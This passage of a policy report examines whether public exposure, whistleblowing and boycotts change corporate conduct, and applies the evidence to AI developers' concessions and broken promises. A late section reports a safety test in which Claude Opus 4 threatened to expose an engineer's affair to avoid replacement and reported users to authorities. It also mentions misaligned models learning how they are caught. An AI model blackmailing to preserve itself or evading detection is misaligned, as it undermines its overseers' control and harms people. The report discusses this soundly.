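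Internal reports also seem to be useful. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) used records from the largest provider of corporate hotlines and found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. A high number of reports can therefore mean that staff trust the hotline. This gives AI developers a reason to publish how many reports they receive, which none had done by January 2026, and gives journalists a reason not to treat a high number as a scandal.

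Reporting to a regulator works only if someone reads the reports. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 people. Critics say the 30 to 50 staff who sift the tips are far too few. The SEC's whistleblower programme has still brought in more than $4 billion in penalties since 2010.

### Publicity and the factory next door

The best evidence that publicity itself changes conduct comes from workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a fixed amount, $40,000 in most regions. The releases described the hazards in detail and went to local newspapers and the trade press.

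The cutoff created something close to an experiment. A factory facing a $41,000 penalty is much like one facing $39,000, but OSHA publicised only the larger penalty. The agency had not announced the rule, so employers had no obvious reason to negotiate their penalties down to just below the cutoff. Johnson (2020) used this in *Regulation by Shaming* to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the penalty.

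OSHA's press releases changed the behaviour of companies they did not mention. After a release about one site, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other sites in the same sector within five kilometres, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the research. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site by at most 48%. Serious accidents also fell, which suggests that employers were making workplaces safer and not just hiding problems from inspectors.

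Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. That estimate depends on the method, and Johnson's 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more. The finding that violations fell is more certain than the estimate.

Employers seem to have worried more about how their workers would react to bad publicity than how their customers would. After a nearby company received bad publicity, companies improved their safety where unions were strong, even if their own workforce had no union, but not where unions were weak. This is probably because workers need some bargaining power to use a news story to demand changes. Johnson (2022) reported that the effect was also larger in areas with healthy local newspapers.

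The Cato Institute published an argument that the policy was unlawful and unfair, because officials were denouncing employers in harsh language on the basis of citations, which are only allegations. The Trump administration discontinued the policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020), though Cato's article says it was relaxed. The objection about fairness also applies to campaigns against AI developers, because publicity punishes a company before anyone has heard its defence, and a correction rarely gets as much attention as the accusation.

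### What happens when newspapers close, and when they look abroad

If press attention restrains companies, misconduct should increase when that attention disappears. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter tested this in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, using 26,450 violations of federal law at 10,647 sites belonging to listed US companies between 2000 and 2017. They compared the change in misconduct at sites whose local newspaper had closed with the change over the same period at sites elsewhere.

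In the three years after a closure, the number of violations rose by 1.1% and the penalties by 15.2%. The larger rise in penalties suggests that the violations became more serious. These figures include only the violations that authorities detected, so the real increase may be larger.

Economic decline could both close a town's newspaper and increase corporate misconduct. To address this, Heese and colleagues looked at closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, the classified advertising site that took away much of the newspapers' income, and found that misconduct also rose after those closures. The effect was concentrated in counties with only one newspaper and among large or frequently reported companies, which had the most press scrutiny to lose.

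Foreign newspapers can matter more than local ones if they reach the people whose money a company needs. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, studied Russia between 1999 and 2002, when managers and controlling shareholders often cheated smaller investors. The Hermitage Fund, which owned stakes in some of the companies involved, lobbied British and American newspapers to write about the abuses. Companies were more likely to reverse an abuse that those newspapers had covered.

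Newspapers might have preferred cases that were about to be resolved, so the researchers predicted coverage from the shares Hermitage owned at the start of the period, which the later outcome of a dispute could not have influenced. The effect remained, and coverage seemed to work partly by damaging the companies' reputation abroad and partly by forcing Russian regulators to act.

Press coverage does not always work. Core and others (2008), cited by Heese and colleagues, found that US companies did not change executive pay in response to it. High pay is usually legal, and the executives who benefit from it would have to accept the cut. Many complaints about AI developers likewise concern legal conduct that benefits the people who would have to change it.

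### Boycotts

Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, studied boycotts of large US companies between 1990 and 2005. In research published in 2008, 53 of 144 targeted companies gave the boycotters at least some of what they wanted, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. A later study of 133 boycotts against 177 companies, summarised by the Kellogg School of Management, found that about a quarter won a concession. Both samples came from newspaper reports and leave out boycotts that no major newspaper covered, so the true success rate must be lower.

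Boycotts rarely did much damage to sales. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) distinguishes "market disruption", which interferes with a company's ability to earn money, from "mediated disruption", which harms its reputation through the press. The most successful boycotts worked mainly through the press, and the amount of coverage was the best predictor of success. QuitGPT, which threatened only a small part of OpenAI's revenue but drew heavy coverage, fits this pattern. Share prices fell more when an established organisation was behind the campaign. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were more likely to give in if their sales or reputation had already been declining.

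Boycotts can also reduce a company's political influence. Targeted companies donate less to election campaigns, and politicians return a larger share of those donations. This could matter for AI developers, which lobby heavily against laws they dislike.

Newer boycotts may be less effective because there are so many. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) counted 213 boycotts in the six largest US newspapers between 1990 and 2007. By comparison, a single campaign against President Trump's business allies targeted more than 50 companies in about 200 days. King has suggested that a company might now do better to "wait it out", according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research.

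### How a company decides whether to give in

The economist David Baron uses the term "private politics" for activists' attempts to change a company's conduct directly, without going through government. In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), Baron and Daniel Diermeier describe a campaign as a demand combined with a threat of harm if the company refuses and a promise of reward if it agrees. The reward might be an endorsement or just an end to the campaign.

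A company that cares only about money should concede if the harm it expects to avoid, plus any reward, exceeds the cost of the change plus the cost of any further demands that conceding would invite. Suppose campaigners ask a developer to delay a product for safety tests. The delay would cost $30 million. If the campaign takes off, it will cost the company $100 million in lost customers and staff. The invented figures below are in millions of dollars.

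| Situation | Expected gain from conceding | Expected cost of conceding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign has a 20% chance of taking off | 20 | 30 | Refuse |
| A leaked document raises the chance to 40% | 40 | 30 | Concede |
| No leak, but campaigners offer an endorsement worth 15 | 20 + 15 = 35 | 30 | Concede |
| Leak, but a 25% chance of the same harm remains after conceding | 40 − 25 = 15 | 30 | Refuse |
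| Leak, and conceding would invite new demands costing 15 | 40 | 30 + 15 = 45 | Refuse |

A leak can change a company's decision without changing the cost of the safety tests. Campaigners who can't increase the threat can sometimes get the same result by offering praise. But they have to be able to stop the pressure, or at least reduce it, because a company has no financial reason to do what its critics ask if they will be equally angry whatever it does. This is a practical problem for the movement against Anthropic, whose members want such different things that no concession would satisfy them all.

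Pressure is also more likely to work when the demand costs the developer less. A 40% risk of harm would justify a pause costing a developer $5 billion only if the harm exceeded $12.5 billion. This helps explain why OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of its customers' complaints, while no leading company paused training after the open letter of March 2023.

To avoid future campaigns, a company may also refuse a demand that would cost little to meet, so that other activists see it as a difficult target. Or it may make a change early so that activists target another company. In 2000 the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, began a campaign against Citigroup over its loans to projects that destroyed forests. It ended the campaign in 2004, when Citigroup adopted an environmental policy for its lending. Bank of America adopted a policy within months, and JPMorgan Chase did so the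 next year.

The model leaves out motives other than money. An executive may share the campaigners' fears, as several who signed *Pacing the Frontier* seem to, or may refuse out of pride. People inside the company also don't know the real probabilities. The model is still useful for judging a campaign in advance, because one can ask what the demand would cost the company, what the company would lose by refusing, and whether agreeing would end the trouble.

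### Naming companies with biased face software

A small body of research has examined pressure on AI products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software misclassified lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time, but darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time.

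In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) checked whether naming the companies had made a difference. They repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
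| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested them the first time and they could have been improving too, from a worse starting point. But the named companies improved rapidly on the group where the audit had found the most errors, which is hard to explain as a coincidence.

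Amazon disputed the new results in early 2019, saying the researchers had tested the wrong feature and used an outdated version. It suspended police use of its face recognition software in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The audits had given campaigners their evidence, but Amazon acted only under much wider political pressure.

The named companies had improved on the published test, but later studies still found differences in accuracy between demographic groups across the industry. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, most of which were less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. These algorithms matched faces to identities, a different task from guessing gender. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley and colleagues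 (2021) tested how well products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google could find faces in degraded images. The products generally made more errors with people who were older, looked masculine or had darker skin. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender-guessing feature.

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes a similarly narrow correction at Facebook. In October 2016 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that advertisers could use "ethnic affinity" to exclude users from seeing their ads. Facebook defended the categories, then removed them three months later for housing, credit and job ads. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint alleging that employers could use another Facebook tool to show job ads only to men.

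### The conditions that recur

In nearly all of these cases, exposure worked through people who could punish the company for its conduct: unionised workers in Johnson's research, foreign investors and regulators in Russia, and prosecutors in the accounting cases. Public disapproval mattered mainly when it gave one of these groups a reason or an opportunity to act. Broad campaigns against companies likewise do best when the target is highly visible and either the government or the press is also pressuring it.

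The allegations were also specific enough to check. An OSHA press release listed the hazards inspectors had found, and anyone with the photographs could have repeated the gender test. Companies often acted quickly when they had a known, affordable remedy, such as installing a guardrail or retraining the software. Exposure seems to have had little effect on executive pay because the people in charge did not want the remedy, even though it was cheap for the company.

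Of the conditions that help exposure and pressure work, continued attention is the easiest for companies to wait out. The newspaper research suggests that conduct gets worse again when nobody is watching, and the Facebook case shows that a company can fix the feature that drew press coverage and leave a similar one in place.

### What transfers badly to AI developers

The deterrent effect of OSHA's press releases depended on many similar employers who had not expected publicity realising they could be next. There are a handful of frontier AI developers, and they already expect reporters to investigate them, so one more story does little to change how likely they think exposure is. Speaking up is also riskier in a small industry. Many of the fraud whistleblowers had to find work in another industry, and an AI researcher would have few places to do the same job if the main companies refused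 to hire them. Leaks are also easier to trace when only a small team knows the secret, and Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, compared with more than 38,000 at the typical organisation in Beri and Baker's sample.

But AI researchers are scarce, which gives them some of the bargaining power that unions gave the workers in Johnson's study. If the finding about unions carries over, press stories about a developer will have more effect when its staff are ready to use them in bargaining.

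Competition makes the largest demands harder to meet. Microsoft improved its product by fixing its face software, and a factory that becomes safer loses little to its competitors. But a developer that stops training a model may lose its lead, so it also has to weigh the advantage this gives its rivals.

The risks of AI are also more disputed than those of a missing workplace guardrail. Experts disagree about how to measure the danger, and no inspector certifies that a model is too dangerous to train. Broken promises, such as a skipped safety test, are closer to the OSHA cases because outsiders can judge them without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

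The hardest difference to address is that the worst harm from AI may not be visible until it is too late to prevent. Fraud leaves evidence in false accounts, and Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 20% on average around the day a fraud came to light. A developer that takes a reckless risk without causing harm may lose nothing, and its shareholders may profit. If the risk does cause harm, the company can't lose more than it is worth, but the damage to everyone else could be far greater. Executives who weigh only the company's losses will therefore accept more danger than the public would.

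Exposure also takes time. Most of the wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's sample was continuing when the whistleblower spoke, and where the end date was known, it had typically lasted about three years. That gave investigators and reporters a chance to stop it. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, unfolded in days. Pressure is more likely to help with decisions made before such an incident, such as how closely a company monitors its tests. Those decisions stay in force for months, and staff can report on them in time to change them.

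## Which demands have AI developers met, and which have they refused?

Frontier AI developers have often made changes after public criticism, but most required little sacrifice and very few slowed a company down. The largest concession so far concerned who controls OpenAI.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its stated aim was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, which capped investors' returns.

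On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit would receive shares and run charitable projects, but would lose control of the company. Investors wanted the change, and in March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

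A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can sue one that doesn't. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could have kept the plan in court past SoftBank's deadline. Critics therefore wrote to them as well as to the company. Early in 2025 a coalition of Californian non-profits asked Bonta to step in. In late April more than 30 people, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several former OpenAI employees, published "Not For Private Gain", an open letter urging the two officials to keep the non-profit in charge.

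On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

Settling the details took almost six more months. Under the final terms of 28 October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the company and appoints its directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee stays under the foundation and can halt a release. In return, OpenAI removed the cap on profits.

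Critics doubt that the foundation's control of OpenAI means much, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. The terms require only two of the foundation's directors to stay off the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to arrange that. The terms are public, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee would stop a profitable release.

The letter came out less than two weeks before OpenAI changed its plan, but the attorneys general had started asking questions months earlier. Their power to delay the deal probably mattered most. The letter-writers gave the two elected officials legal arguments and made it harder for them to approve the original plan quietly.

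### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published proposals for regulating the largest AI developers. Anthony Cimino, who runs its federal affairs team, says policymakers wanted to see how the proposals might look as law, so the company wrote a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the text on 16 October.

Anthropic's draft bill would have required developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could have blocked a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's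 control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that the bill would not have let the government block a model likely to kill only a few people.

Only the Commerce Department could have asked for a block, and only from a federal court in Washington. According to Wiblin, the department would also have had to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, the judge would not have had to defer to its view, and any order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Wiblin thinks this would have undone most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York.

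Safety advocates were angry that this bill came from Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill, and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is now. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators who needed no licence would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

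Bullock was less critical of the bill as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him calling it "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other developers had. Bullock also thought the shutdown power might be weak because a president who disliked a particular company could abuse a strong one. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear this after its fights with the Trump administration. He suggests letting state attorneys general petition the court as well.

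Anthropic first defended the draft as "sensible policies". By 20 October it had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part on state law. In a longer reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino promised to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He said it was probably time to revisit the risk thresholds. He defended making the government meet a meaningful standard in court, though he agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Wiblin objected that states would still be unable to halt a model themselves.

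On 30 November Amodei went further, writing that any federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go beyond it in most areas, according to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that he also wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases.

The critics don't fully explain the second shift, because the politics had changed too. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, which made it less useful to offer Republicans a limit on state laws. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, released a plan to let stricter state laws survive that bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA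 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic's October promise is easier to attribute to the critics, because it came within four days of the leak and before the election.

### The cases side by side

The table compares 19 demands on AI developers. Companies rarely publish what a concession costs them, so the costs listed are rough judgements. For refused demands, the cost is what the company would have incurred by agreeing.

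| Demand | How it became public | What the company changed | Time taken | Cost | Authority behind it? | Could outsiders check? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: leave Project Maven (2018) | Staff letter | Let the contract lapse and ruled out weapons work | About two months | Low: about $15 million at first | No | Partly | Weapons rule lasted until 2025 |
| Google: end Dragonfly, the censored search app (2018) | Leak to The Intercept | Ended the project | Under a year | High: a return to China's search market | Some: the vice-president objected | Yes, a launch would be visible | Yes |
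| All developers: pause training for six months (2023) | Open letter | Nothing | – | Very high | No | No | – |
| Google: drop Project Nimbus (2024) | Staff sit-ins | Nothing, and fired about 50 staff | – | High: a share of $1.2 billion | No | Partly | – |
| OpenAI: free former staff to criticise it (2024) | Vox report and leaked papers | Dropped the clause and released most former staff | A week | Low | No | Yes, through former staff | Yes, as far as is known |
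| Microsoft: withdraw its image generator until safer (2024) | Employee's public letters | Updated some safety features | About three months | Low | No | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI: keep the non-profit in control (2025) | OpenAI's plan, then open letters | Kept it in control, but removed the profit cap | Four months, then six on the details | Moderate | Yes: two attorneys general | Partly | So far |
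| OpenAI: bring back GPT-4o (2025) | Users' posts | Restored it for paying users | A week | Low | No | Yes | Six months |
| Meta: stop chatbots flirting with children (2025) | Leak to Reuters | Removed the rules and restricted chats with teenagers | Weeks | Low | Yes: state attorneys general, after publication | Partly, as the new rules are secret | Unclear |
| Several developers: publish whistleblowing policies (2025) | Campaign | Anthropic published a partial policy and OpenAI expanded its own | Five to six months | Low | Partly: SB 53 | Yes | Yes |
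| xAI: stop Grok undressing people (2026) | Victims' posts and the press | Restricted the tool twice | Two weeks | Low | Yes: several regulators | Yes | Only in part |
| OpenAI: cancel its Pentagon contract (2026) | OpenAI's announcement | Added wording on surveillance | Three days | Low | No, the government wanted the contract | Barely | Unclear |
| OpenAI: warn police about dangerous users (2026) | Leak to The Wall Street Journal | Promised direct police contacts, having already loosened its criteria | Six days | Low | Yes: Canadian ministers | No | Unclear |
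| Google: refuse classified military work (2026) | Staff letter | Nothing | – | High | No, the government wanted the contract | No | – |
| Anthropic: keep its promise to pause alone (2026) | Anthropic's revised policy | Nothing | – | High | No | Yes | – |
| Anthropic: slow down (2026) | Staff statement and protests | Delayed one training run by at least six weeks | Four months | Moderate | No | No | Due to end in January |
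| Anthropic: strengthen its draft bill (2026) | Leak to Politico | Promised new wording, then backed a federal floor | Four days, then six weeks | Low | No | Yes, once the text is public | Too early to say |
| OpenAI: let outside assessors work inside (2026) | Altman's promise, then the fired researchers' letter | Signed four agreements, with limits | Two months | Moderate | Weak: a voluntary White House accord | Partly | Too early to say |
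| All developers: stop building superintelligence (2026) | Protests and a bill in Congress | Nothing | – | Very high | Not yet | No | – |

Cost is the clearest difference between the demands that led to concessions and those that companies refused. The companies changed something in 14 of the 19 cases, and ten of those changes were cheap. All five demands that they refused outright would have been expensive to meet. Two concerned government contracts, and the other three were for companies to stop training or keep a promise to stop. The only very costly concession was Google's decision to end Dragonfly, which had offered it a way back into China.

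The companies partly create this pattern by choosing what to concede. Microsoft improved its filters when its critic wanted the product taken off the market. OpenAI's critics wanted the Pentagon contract cancelled, but the company only added wording. If the cost column showed the cost of meeting the original demands, both cases would move to the expensive group.

Officials with power over the company backed four demands, and the company changed something each time. Their support may not explain the changes, though, because officials tend to join in when the harm is already obvious, and Meta had removed its worst rules before any of them spoke. Officials can also make a concession harder to undo. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again six months after restoring it, but it would have to face two attorneys general if it took control away from the foundation.

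Staff support has become a less reliable way to get demands met. It helped end Google's part in Maven and Dragonfly, but Google's staff later failed to stop Nimbus or the classified contract. It still works well when a company's policy harms the employees themselves, as OpenAI's exit agreements did.

Competition from rival products matters only if the people complaining are customers. Many ChatGPT users threatened to leave, but most of the women and children in Grok's pictures had no subscription to cancel, so they needed regulators to act for them.

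Most of the successful demands were specific, but so were most of the refused ones. The 2023 letter, for example, stated how long the pause should last and which models it should cover. Rohin Shah, who leads the team working on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, explains why a precise request still helps. In a December 2025 interview, from which Wiblin published extracts, he said that building a model like Gemini means satisfying perhaps 100 requirements at once, and that improving one can unexpectedly upset others. A company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah advises outsiders to treat companies as apathetic instead of hostile, spell out what they should do, and show that it won't hurt anything else they care about. That is good advice for people requesting a filter or a test, but it can't help those who want a company to stop training, since stopping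 would obviously harm its other goals.

Companies seem about as willing to agree to a change when outsiders can't check it as when they can. Checking matters afterwards, when outsiders want to know whether the company followed through. Reporters could try Grok and show that the fix was incomplete, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many users it now reports to the police.

When a company claims to be more responsible than its rivals, critics can hold it to that claim. In September Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". When the draft bill leaked a month later, critics could quote the company's own principles, and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a developer with a reputation for safety suddenly on the defensive. Anthropic's quick reply suggests that the criticism hurt. But its reputation for safety has not led it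 to restore its promise to pause.

These 19 cases are not a fair sample of the demands made on AI developers, because a demand that a company ignores and no newspaper reports leaves no record. The real share of refusals is almost certainly higher than five in 19.

### AIWI's perfect record

The AI Whistleblower Initiative reports a much better result for people who speak up. Of the six named whistleblowers whose stories it has published, AIWI says that "100% of cases resulted in company impact". The six are:

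- Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.
- Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google over Dragonfly.
- Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out after executives blocked the publication of her research on the risks of language models.
- Frances Haugen, who leaked internal research from Facebook.
- Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla.
- Shane Jones, the Microsoft employee who complained about its image generator, Copilot Designer.

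The figure depends on what counts as impact. AIWI includes greater public or regulatory scrutiny, but a company can go through a hearing without changing what it does. AIWI's summaries list a change at the company in only four of the six cases, those of Poulson, Gebru, Krupski and Jones. For Haugen and Kokotajlo, they list scrutiny and new laws. But OpenAI did drop its non-disparagement clause in Kokotajlo's case, so five out of six would be a fairer count. AIWI nevertheless wrote in a newsletter that "some form of company-level change resulted" in every case.

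Some of the changes were small or had other causes. Microsoft never took Copilot Designer off the market. Tesla recalled two million cars, but US regulators had been investigating its driver-assistance software since 2021, and AIWI claims only that Krupski's reports contributed. The newsletter credits Kokotajlo with influencing SB 53 but later says the direct link between his case and the policy is unknown.

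The choice of cases probably inflates the figure even more. AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases and has published 22, which it chose because they concerned AI safety or frontier developers, not because they succeeded. But it could only find cases that had attracted attention, and a case is less likely to do so if the company changed nothing. AIWI gives no rate of impact for the 16 anonymous cases or the unpublished ones, so its 100% figure covers fewer than one in ten of the cases it knows about. It also invited the whistleblowers to review and endorse their own stories.

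The collection shows that one insider can set off events that lead to a recall or a cancelled project, but not how likely this is. It also records harm to some of the insiders who tried. Krupski won two court cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI says he is still unemployed.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise may matter less than a changed product, because a company can withdraw a promise later. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do, whatever its competitors did. This was the strongest promise any leading developer had made, and no law required it.

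In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the promise. The new text separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the stricter measures in the second group. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

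Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors raced ahead. He has a point, because the remaining leaders might be less careful and Anthropic would lose its influence over them. But the competition was already fierce in 2023, and a promise to pause alone has value only if the company keeps it when pausing puts it at a disadvantage. Under the new version of Anthropic's policy, a developer that is slightly behind its rivals never has to stop, however dangerous its models are.

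Nobody could make Anthropic keep the promise, because no contract or regulator enforced it. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework but lets the developer rewrite that framework. Anthropic lost some trust over the change, which nine months later gave the signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement one of their best arguments.

Anthropic has since made smaller promises. In June 2026 it offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called a pledge that it would never have to keep. The November training delay doesn't depend on rivals, but Diario TI reports that Amodei presented it and his other voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Amodei). So Anthropic itself now decides whether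 to stop. Some legislators want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

### Do companies keep promises made under pressure?

The largest test so far concerns eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to accept in 2023, and that Apple joined in 2024. They included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting what models can and cannot do. The companies faced no penalty for breaking them.

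Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

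The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Their average score was 17% according to the study's summary, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The results section gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores described there average 17%.)

A zero means that a company had published no adequate evidence of keeping its promise, which doesn't prove that it broke it. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail, and some of those scoring zero hardly develop models at all. The scores can also be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. Eight months after the study's cut-off date, Reuters published the rules that had let Meta's chatbots flirt with children.

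Judging by the individual scores, companies seem best at keeping promises that suit them. All 16 had reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and no company could show that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI. The study doesn't show how much the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what would count as fulfilling them, and that companies publish a progress report, for example after six months.

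Shah doubts that outsiders should seek firm commitments. Speaking for himself, not Google, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with a podcast on AI risk, that the best safety measures change too quickly. A few years ago, many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about AI safety so that the models could help with the research. Now many would rather remove it, partly because a misaligned model could use it to learn how its developers plan to catch it. A company that had promised to include such writing would now have to do something harmful or break its promise.

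His second objection is that such promises don't hold, because a company can abandon a commitment made in a blog post if it wants to. His example was Anthropic, which had already softened the wording of its scaling policy. He said this before the policy's third version came out, and that version supported his point. He thinks Anthropic was right to remove much of the strong language but should not have used it in the first place. He would rather see outside auditors with good access to the companies, or detailed scorecards by specialists who keep up with the research.

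Shah works for a developer that prefers not to make commitments, so his view suits his employer. His interviewer, Wiblin, replied that outsiders who don't know whether to trust a company can hardly campaign for it to "do the right thing", and that they need something definite to ask for. A broken commitment is also more useful to them than none, because everyone can see the change. Journalists and campaigners could confront Anthropic in 2026 only because it had written its promise down in 2023. Shah's objection is weaker when someone else can enforce the promise, as the attorneys general can at OpenAI. The auditors he prefers also depend on companies keeping their word about access, and OpenAI's agreements with its assessors already fall short of what Altman promised.

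### Does criticism teach companies to say less?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page report on its safety tests. In one test, testers put the model in a fictional company and let it read emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. When they prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, it often threatened to reveal the affair unless it could keep running. In another test, it reported its users to the authorities for apparent wrongdoing. News outlets ran headlines saying that the model would scheme and blackmail, and people on social media said the results made them distrust Claude and Anthropic.

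Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, worried that other companies would learn to keep quiet. Any developer could have run similar tests, but the developer that published its results got the bad press. She noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, and that Google had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model came out. Those decisions came before the criticism of Claude, so the criticism can't have caused them.

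She replied that hiding results would breed mistrust and slow the adoption of AI, since businesses want to know what they are buying. She also thought the press should explain what such tests are for. The blackmail took place in an invented scenario that testers had designed to force a hard choice, and Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher she quotes, argued that the main readers of these reports are specialists who track the risks, and that they need the information even if the public finds it alarming.

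The record since then supports her, at least for the leading developers. According to thezvi, the risk reports published by Anthropic and OpenAI often reveal things that embarrass the companies, and Google's occasionally do. Anthropic's stock market listing showed that the bad publicity had not ruined it. But nobody can count the results that companies decided not to publish, so a chilling effect could go unnoticed.

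Outsiders can reduce the penalty for openness by criticising silence at least as hard as bad news. Scorecards already do this crudely. Similarly, if campaigners attack only companies that break strong promises, other companies will learn to make weak ones. Critics called Google's first safety framework weak because it never used the word "commit", but Shah thinks the omission made it a more honest guide to what Google would do.

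## What must AI developers disclose by law?

Safety laws require AI developers to tell the public or a government agency about dangers to people. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about risks to their investment. An event may have to be disclosed under one and not the other. For example, a model that deceives its testers may be a reportable incident in California without affecting the share price, while the loss of a big customer worries shareholders but endangers nobody.

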